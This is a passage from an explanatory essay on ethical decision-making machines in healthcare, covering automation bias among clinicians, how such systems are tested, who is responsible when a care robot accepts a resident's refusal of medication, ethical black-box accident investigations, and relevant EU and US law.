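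Never reconsidering would be dangerous too, because a casualty who looked stable may start bleeding internally. A sensible compromise is to switch only if the other patient's need is greater by some margin. A tiny margin might have been enough for Winfield's robot, but in a hospital the size of the margin is an ethical choice, because a large one favours whoever arrived first. Taking away a patient's ventilator does more harm than reordering a waiting list, so it should require a larger margin. Some of the medics in DARPA's programme give weight to staying with their current patients, perhaps partly because they recognise that treatment takes time.

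### Do clinicians catch a machine's mistakes?

Many of these designs rely on a clinician to reject bad advice, but experiments on diagnosis suggest that clinicians often don't. The tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows that even experts can follow advice they would otherwise have rejected, but its figures don't predict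 error rates in practice, because the product was fictitious and made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.

More recent results are mixed. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper also cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review that appears to describe the same study, reports that incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without advice.

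More advanced training may help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study of breast imaging, found that it had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the study included only 20 residents and used written cases. Systematic errors are also a problem. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study at several centres in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

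These experiments tested medical advice in cases with a correct answer, so they don't measure how readily clinicians defer to advice about values. There is reason to expect clinicians' review to work less well for that kind of advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and no test can reveal that a program gave too little weight to a patient's refusal in the way a biopsy can reveal a tumour that a radiologist dismissed. The same review article reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

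The reviewer may not see the value judgement. A nurse who reads "stay at home" can check the symptoms, but she can't tell from the advice that the system treats a missed emergency as only twice as bad as a wasted trip. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A clinician who relies on software may not think to ask whether a patient is under pressure from relatives if the software never prompts her to.

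Reviewers also see one case at a time, while a bias may appear only over many cases. Suppose a system favours the medic's own unit in 60 per cent of close decisions. No single decision would look wrong, because the injuries are comparable. Over 20 such decisions, the system would favour her unit about 12 times, but a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. If the software copies the medic's preferences, she is probably the least likely to notice the bias. Someone else needs to look at the combined records, as the Pittsburgh policy requires for its ventilator decisions.

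### What agreement with ethicists can show

MedEthEx, METHAD and the Andersons' robot were all tested mainly by comparing their answers with ethicists' judgements. This is a useful first test because it is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk, and can expose serious faults, such as METHAD's error about refusals, before a patient encounters them. A system that contradicts nearly every ethicist on an easy case shouldn't proceed to further testing or use.

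The percentage of answers that match the ethicists' is a weak measure of safety. Suppose a system gave the ethicists' answer to all 28 of the Andersons' dilemmas, and that these were a random sample of the situations it would meet in use. Its true error rate could still be about 10 per cent, since a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 28 right. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases with no errors. The percentage also counts all errors equally, although an unnecessary reminder is much less serious than treatment against a patient's will.

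In a written dilemma, the ethicist and the machine usually work from the same description. If it wrongly says that the patient refused because the robot misheard, they can still agree on what to do. A single dilemma also leaves out what happens next. An ethicist asked at any moment whether Winfield's robot could acceptably head for H, or for H2, would presumably have said yes to both. The robot could have passed that test every half second and still saved nobody in 42 per cent of its runs.

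Winfield consulted a philosopher, Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, about the rescue robot. In his Robohub article, she says he can claim that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. A system's agreement with ethicists on written cases supports a similarly modest claim.

### What better tests would involve

Testers should deliberately construct rare conflicts, because a random sample will contain too few. They should also report the worst results separately from the average. Some small rule-based systems can be tested exhaustively. Dennis and colleagues checked their procedure with four possible actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes. That gives 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in total, and the model checker covered them all. METHAD's twenty inputs have too many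 combinations to check them all, but a program could still search for those in which METHAD overrides a competent patient.

The tests should also include faulty information. Researchers could make a care robot mishear one refusal in 20, lose its connection, or receive a report late, and then measure how often these faults lead to harm. Some experiments by Winfield's group would suit such a test. In them, the robot called out "danger!" and did not intervene if the other robot replied "ok, understood". This approach respects the choice of a person who knows the risk and accepts it. But someone who says "ok" without listening, or whose words the robot mishears, could walk into the hole.

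People affected by the decisions should help judge them. Residents could act out a refusal with the robot and say, both at the time and a week later, whether its response was respectful. Patients who have refused treatment could review the advice that MedEthEx or METHAD would have given their doctors. For triage, the judges should include people who would lose priority under the rule, since the people it favours are likely to find it fair.

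Finally, researchers need to measure what happens in use. A care home could first have the software record what it would have done while staff make the decisions. If the results look safe, the home could introduce the robot on some wards and compare missed doses, injuries, unnecessary calls and complaints with those on the other wards. Suppose the robot prevented five dangerous missed doses a month but caused 100 extra visits from nurses to residents who wanted to be left alone. Residents and staff would then know what trade-off they were being asked to accept, though the figures alone wouldn't show whether it was worthwhile.

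## Who is answerable for the machine's choice

Careful testing can make bad outcomes rarer, but it won't prevent all of them. Suppose a care robot brings a resident her heart tablet at eight in the evening. She refuses it, and the robot accepts this without calling the nurse. At eight the next morning a care worker finds her seriously ill, and her doctors blame the missed dose.

Perhaps nobody did anything wrong. If she had thought her refusal through, she was entitled to it, and few people would blame a nurse for respecting it. The outcome alone doesn't show that the robot chose badly. But if she refused because she thought she had already taken the tablet, the robot left her without help she would have wanted, and her family will want to know who is answerable.

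### What each person controlled

People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee. In this incident that differs a good deal from one party to the next:

| Party | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Which facts the robot can record, which actions it can take, how far its settings can go | That some residents will refuse medicines that are dangerous to miss |
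| Ethicist who supplied the cases | The answers to the cases | How a rule should treat those cases, but not where someone will use it |
| Care home | Whether to use the robot, the fixed rules, staffing, who may change the settings | Which residents take heart drugs, and how often staff look in on them |
| Nurse on duty | Her rounds and her response to calls | That a tablet was due, but not that the resident had refused it |
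| Person who set the values | The weights and the limit on risk | The effect of the settings, if someone had shown her examples |

Who deserves the most blame depends on why the robot stayed silent. If it had no way to record which medicine she refused, the designer left out a fact that any nurse would have mentioned. If the robot relied on a list of essential medicines and nobody had added her new heart drug, the home failed to maintain the list. If a manager had raised the weight on autonomy to reduce calls and switched off the risk limit, the manager is more answerable than the designer, but a designer who allowed the limit to be switched off without a warning shares the blame.

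The ethicist's responsibility is harder to judge. Suppose she approved of the robot accepting a patient's refusal of a painkiller, and an engineer then let the robot apply her answer to heart drugs. Her answer was good, but it was about a different case. She is more responsible if she knew that the robot would generalise from her answers and never asked how far.

The nurse had the least control, but she is the easiest to blame because she was on duty. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) mentions research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. If the home had told the nurse that the robot would report dangerous refusals, she had little reason to check for herself.

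### Designers, a network or nobody

*Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* calls a robot with ethical principles an ethical agent but holds its human designers responsible for what it does. This view at least keeps people from blaming the robot, which they tend to do. It suits the Andersons' machines, because the same small team chose the duties, the cases and the tasks, but it fits an adjustable robot less well, since the designer may never learn what settings a home has chosen.

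Others worry that sometimes nobody will be fully responsible. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues explain how such a gap could arise in law. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it is defective, and ordinary product liability applies. They think the same is true of an implicit ethical agent. But the maker of an explicit one can promise only that it will always take certain considerations into account. One bad outcome doesn't break that promise, so a court would have to ask something closer to whether the machine took due care.

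The law could close the gap by making someone pay regardless of fault. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues fear that this would discourage people from developing such machines and give companies little incentive to reveal how theirs work. They also suggest that the blame might fall on the supplier of the ethical reasoning component rather than the robot's manufacturer.

For the robot in this incident, the gap looks small. Its choices depended on two weights, a risk limit and a case library, so anyone could have entered a refused heart drug before it went into service and seen what it would do. Failing to run that check is ordinary carelessness. The gap would be wider for a robot run by a language model, because its makers couldn't work out its answer from a few settings. Even then, somebody would have decided to let an unpredictable machine handle refusals of heart drugs.

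Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, separate three worries: people may blame the robot when they should blame its developer or owner, there may be nobody to blame, and a robot can't be punished in any obvious way. They treat the lack of anyone to blame as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. With self-driving cars, for example, the law could hold manufacturers or owners fully responsible, or require all users to pay a tax or insurance premium that covers the victims. They also cite the comparison with a dog's owner, who can be answerable for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

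Insurance would pay for the resident's care, but her daughter wouldn't learn from it whether anyone had acted wrongly. Formosa and Ryan concede that collective schemes can leave a "retribution gap", the unmet wish to see a particular person punished. That wish isn't a good enough reason to find a culprit. The more serious drawback is that a home has less reason to find out which setting caused the harm if its insurer always pays and its premiums don't rise.

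### The case against building moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, would avoid these problems by keeping such machines off the market. They are concerned with robots that reason morally without real-time human input, so an adviser like MedEthEx is not their main target. They examine the usual reasons for building these robots and reject them all:

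- **They are inevitable.** A machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, as a therapy dog does. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises the operator and leaves the decision to her.
- **They prevent harm.** Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors. Nobody proposed giving them moral reasoning.
- **Complex robots are unpredictable and need ethics to govern them.** People can instead restrict where such a robot works. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it does no harm because all it does is play Go.
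- **The public will trust them.** It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to expect people to trust it. Transparency and certification of the way designers work would be a better basis for trust.
- **They prevent misuse.** If an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, it isn't clear whether fetching it would be misuse or good service.
- **They would reason better than people.** This assumes an agreed standard of moral truth. People who hand their decisions to machines may also lose moral skills that are part of a good life.
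- **Building them teaches us about morality.** Human moral judgement depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation, so programming an ethical theory reveals little about it.

The argument about trust has some force against robots whose makers cannot predict what the robots will do. The last argument is weaker, because programming an ethical theory can improve people's moral judgments even if it does not explain how they think. GenEth, for instance, detected that its ethicist had given opposite answers to cases she had described identically.

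Formosa and Ryan reply to each of these points and to several others. They answer the objection that ethicists disagree by saying that people also have to make decisions while they disagree, and that medicine has a broad, though not universal, consensus on its principles. They accept that losing moral skills is a real danger in care work, but say it depends on how much people hand over to machines, since one machine in a laboratory doesn't deskill anyone. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but their main objection is to the claim that this is true of every machine.

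### When "safe" is not enough

van Wynsberghe and Robbins want developers to stop calling these machines moral and build what they call "safe robots". Formosa and Ryan consider the choice between safe and moral a false one. They argue that safety is insufficient in three situations: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with a different value. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes her medicine, which would ignore her right to refuse it.

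Suppose a "safe" robot is one that reports every refusal. In the incident, the resident with the heart tablet would have been better off with such a robot. But under this definition only her health matters, and her neighbour, who has thought carefully about her own tablets, would have no privacy.

The word doesn't settle conflicts between two physical harms either. Suppose the only nurse on duty is sitting with a man who often falls. The missed tablet has a 1 in 200 chance of seriously harming the woman tonight, and the man has a 1 in 300 chance of falling if the nurse leaves him to see her. Assuming the nurse's visit would prevent the harm to the woman, calling the nurse is better if a fall is less than one and a half times as bad as that harm. Someone has to compare how bad the two harms are before anyone can say which action is safer.

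This shows that somebody must weigh the values, but not that it must be the robot. Staff could decide in advance that the robot should report refusals of heart drugs but not of vitamins, and it would then need only a list. In Moor's terms it would probably be an implicit agent. Formosa and Ryan limit their argument in much the same way. They want machines to make moral judgements only where handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Their favourite example is a self-driving car about to crash, which has no time to ask anyone. The care robot has hours, but, as with the Andersons' robot, asking the nurse whether to report a refusal would already reveal it.

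A list works better for a few medicines with clear instructions. It becomes unwieldy when the right response also depends on the resident's wishes, the time since her last dose and how busy the nurse is. A robot that weighs those factors is then easier to maintain, and possibly easier to check.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins also propose a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". As worded, a manufacturer could comply by deleting the claim from its brochure and selling the same robot. That might even make things worse, because a home that buys a "safe" robot is less likely to ask what it does when a resident says no.

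### Staging a robot accident

Whoever is answerable, the family first needs to find out what happened. Winfield and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that no established process existed for investigating accidents with social robots, meaning robots that work closely with people, and that a family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. They proposed fitting every robot with an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft. RoboTIPS, a British project they belong to, then tested the idea by staging accidents.

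In the care-robot scenario, an old woman called Rose lives at home with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the kitchen floor while the robot wanders about the flat. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, which took place in April 2022 in a studio flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield's colleagues played the resident (renamed Ross, since all the volunteers were men), the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot.

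Two investigators who knew nothing of the circumstances then inspected the scene and the humanoid Pepper robot, interviewed everyone, and read the recorder's data. They correctly worked out the robot's role, although some testimony was unreliable. A new team did the same when the project staged the full version that July, according to RoboTIPS (2025). Winfield kept the pilot's findings secret so that the project could use the scenario again.

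The 2020 paper had already worked through a fictional investigation of Rose's fall, which shows what the method is meant to produce. Rose slipped after climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, so the robot didn't cause the accident. The robot failed to raise the alarm because it kept losing its connection to the flat's sensors, and the cleaner's disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's own sensors. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. She had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it relied on the same connection and wouldn't have worked. The fictional investigators recommend a backup link through the mobile network and alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose.

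The project has published more about a later exercise with a powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps the arms lift. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents in one staged day at a warehouse. "Paul", wearing the frame, gets into a scuffle with "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face.

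The investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power during the second accident, because every reading fell to zero. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a real fault that day had stopped it from capturing his muscle signals.

Even the zeros were ambiguous, since a broken recorder could also produce them. The investigators therefore suggested a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. They also had trouble interpreting the data and wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team. They thought that reading the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

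None of these exercises involved a robot that worked properly and made a questionable choice. In the toy-robot scenario that RoboTIPS ran in 2023, for example, a virus had changed how a robotic dog behaved towards a girl. A questionable choice by a working robot is a problem for why-because analysis, the investigators' method, which links events to their causes and includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. Everyone agrees that Rose's robot should have called for help, but people disagree about whether the care robot should have called the nurse, so the investigators can't list that missing call as an unevent without first taking a side.

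### What a log must hold

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the project's draft standard for the recorder. The standard covers sensors, motors, battery level, sound, pictures and more, and includes an optional field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. The only required fields in the robot's operating records are the time and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data, so a manufacturer could comply without recording any decisions.

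To reconstruct why the robot accepted the refusal, an investigator would need:

- the sound of what the resident said, the robot's transcription of it, and how certain the robot was that she had refused;
- the name of the medicine, the harm that staff had entered for missing it, and who entered that and when;
- every action the robot considered, including calling the nurse, with the scores for each;
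- the rules, weights, limits and stored cases in force at that moment, and who last changed them;
- the rule or comparison that decided the matter;
- any message the robot sent, whether it arrived and what the recipient did;
- each later occasion on which the robot reconsidered and again stayed silent;
- a heartbeat, so that a gap in the log doesn't look like a decision to do nothing.

The draft standard lets manufacturers define extra fields, so they could record most of this there. It also requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. With a similar entry for each value setting, the family could see who chose it.

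With such a log, investigators could rerun the decision. Suppose it records the Dublin robot's settings from the earlier example, with weights of 0.7 for autonomy and 0.3 for wellbeing and the risk limit off. Accepting the refusal of a heart drug then scores 0.30 higher than the alternative, and the library contains a similar case in which the practitioner approved of accepting. With equal weights, the difference would have been 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.30, and the robot would have called the nurse. It would also have called her if the risk limit had been on or the practitioner had judged the stored case differently.

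Why-because analysis counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. The weights, the missing limit and the practitioner's judgement all pass that test, so the analysis can't divide the blame among the people behind them. Investigators can do that only if they know what each person understood at the time. A manager who had seen a warning that the robot might now ignore a patient's refusal of heart drugs is more to blame than one who had seen only a slider marked "autonomy".

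The log also has to keep its entries long enough, because the recorder overwrites the oldest ones when it is full. If it makes one entry a second, as the exoskeleton's did, and has room for 40,000, it holds about 11 hours. The care worker found the resident 12 hours after her refusal, so the entry from that moment would already be gone. The recorder could avoid this by storing decisions separately from the sensor readings, which take up much more space.

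A detailed log can also undermine the resident's privacy. If she didn't want the nurse to know she had refused, a recording that staff can play back defeats the purpose of the robot's silence. The home could keep the log sealed unless there is an accident or she asks for it.

Winfield and colleagues want the recorder to help establish responsibility, but they model investigations on aviation, which keeps learning from accidents separate from deciding who is liable. Staff speak more openly if nobody can use what they say to punish them. A care home could protect interviews in this way, but withholding the robot's log from an injured resident would be hard to justify, since she may have no other evidence.

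### What the law requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must design the systems to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. A hospital using such a system must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Patients can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

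These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act requires the provider of a triage tool to test it against thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The Act doesn't specify how much worse the tool should treat a missed emergency than a wasted trip. A provider could set the ratio at ten or fifty, document it and comply. The care robot's use as a medication reminder isn't listed in Annex III. The robot would normally count as high-risk only if a product law, such as the one on medical devices, required an outside body to assess it.

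Whether the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) applies depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. A robot sold to monitor a patient's treatment is more likely to be a medical device than one sold as a companion that also gives reminders. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, which requires an outside assessment. It is in the highest class, III, if those decisions could cause death, which could well be true of a triage tool. The manufacturer must show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. This weighing covers missed emergencies and missed doses, but respecting a patient's refusal is not a medical benefit, so the regulation gives little guidance on how much it should count.

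The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and would cover many robots with moving parts. If a robot's safety functions rely on software that changes its own behaviour, the manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But the regulation is mainly about dangers from the machine itself, so it would help if the robot had knocked the resident over, but probably not if it had failed to remind her about her tablet.

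Her best route to compensation may be the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the needs of the group it is meant for. Care-home residents often have poor memories, so she could argue that a robot designed for them should not take one refusal of a heart drug as final. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, so a missing log is less useful as a defence.

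The directive doesn't make the ethicist liable merely for supplying cases. It normally doesn't make the nurse liable either, or a manager who only uses a setting the manufacturer provided. Claims against them or the home would depend on national negligence rules, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

A 2016 American statute excludes some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised in January 2026). Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. An adviser like MedEthEx, with four readable clauses, might qualify. A triage tool whose cost ratio the nurse can't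 see arguably shouldn't, though the guidance doesn't prescribe a ratio. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly or a robot that acts by itself.

None of these laws specifies how a manufacturer should weigh a refusal against a risk to health, but liability may influence the choice. Under the European directive, a resident who is injured after the robot respects her refusal may have a claim. If the robot instead repeatedly reports her to the nurse against her wishes, she has no claim unless the reports injure her, and that injury would probably have to be medically recognised psychological harm. A cautious manufacturer would therefore set the robot to call the nurse, whatever the residents prefer.
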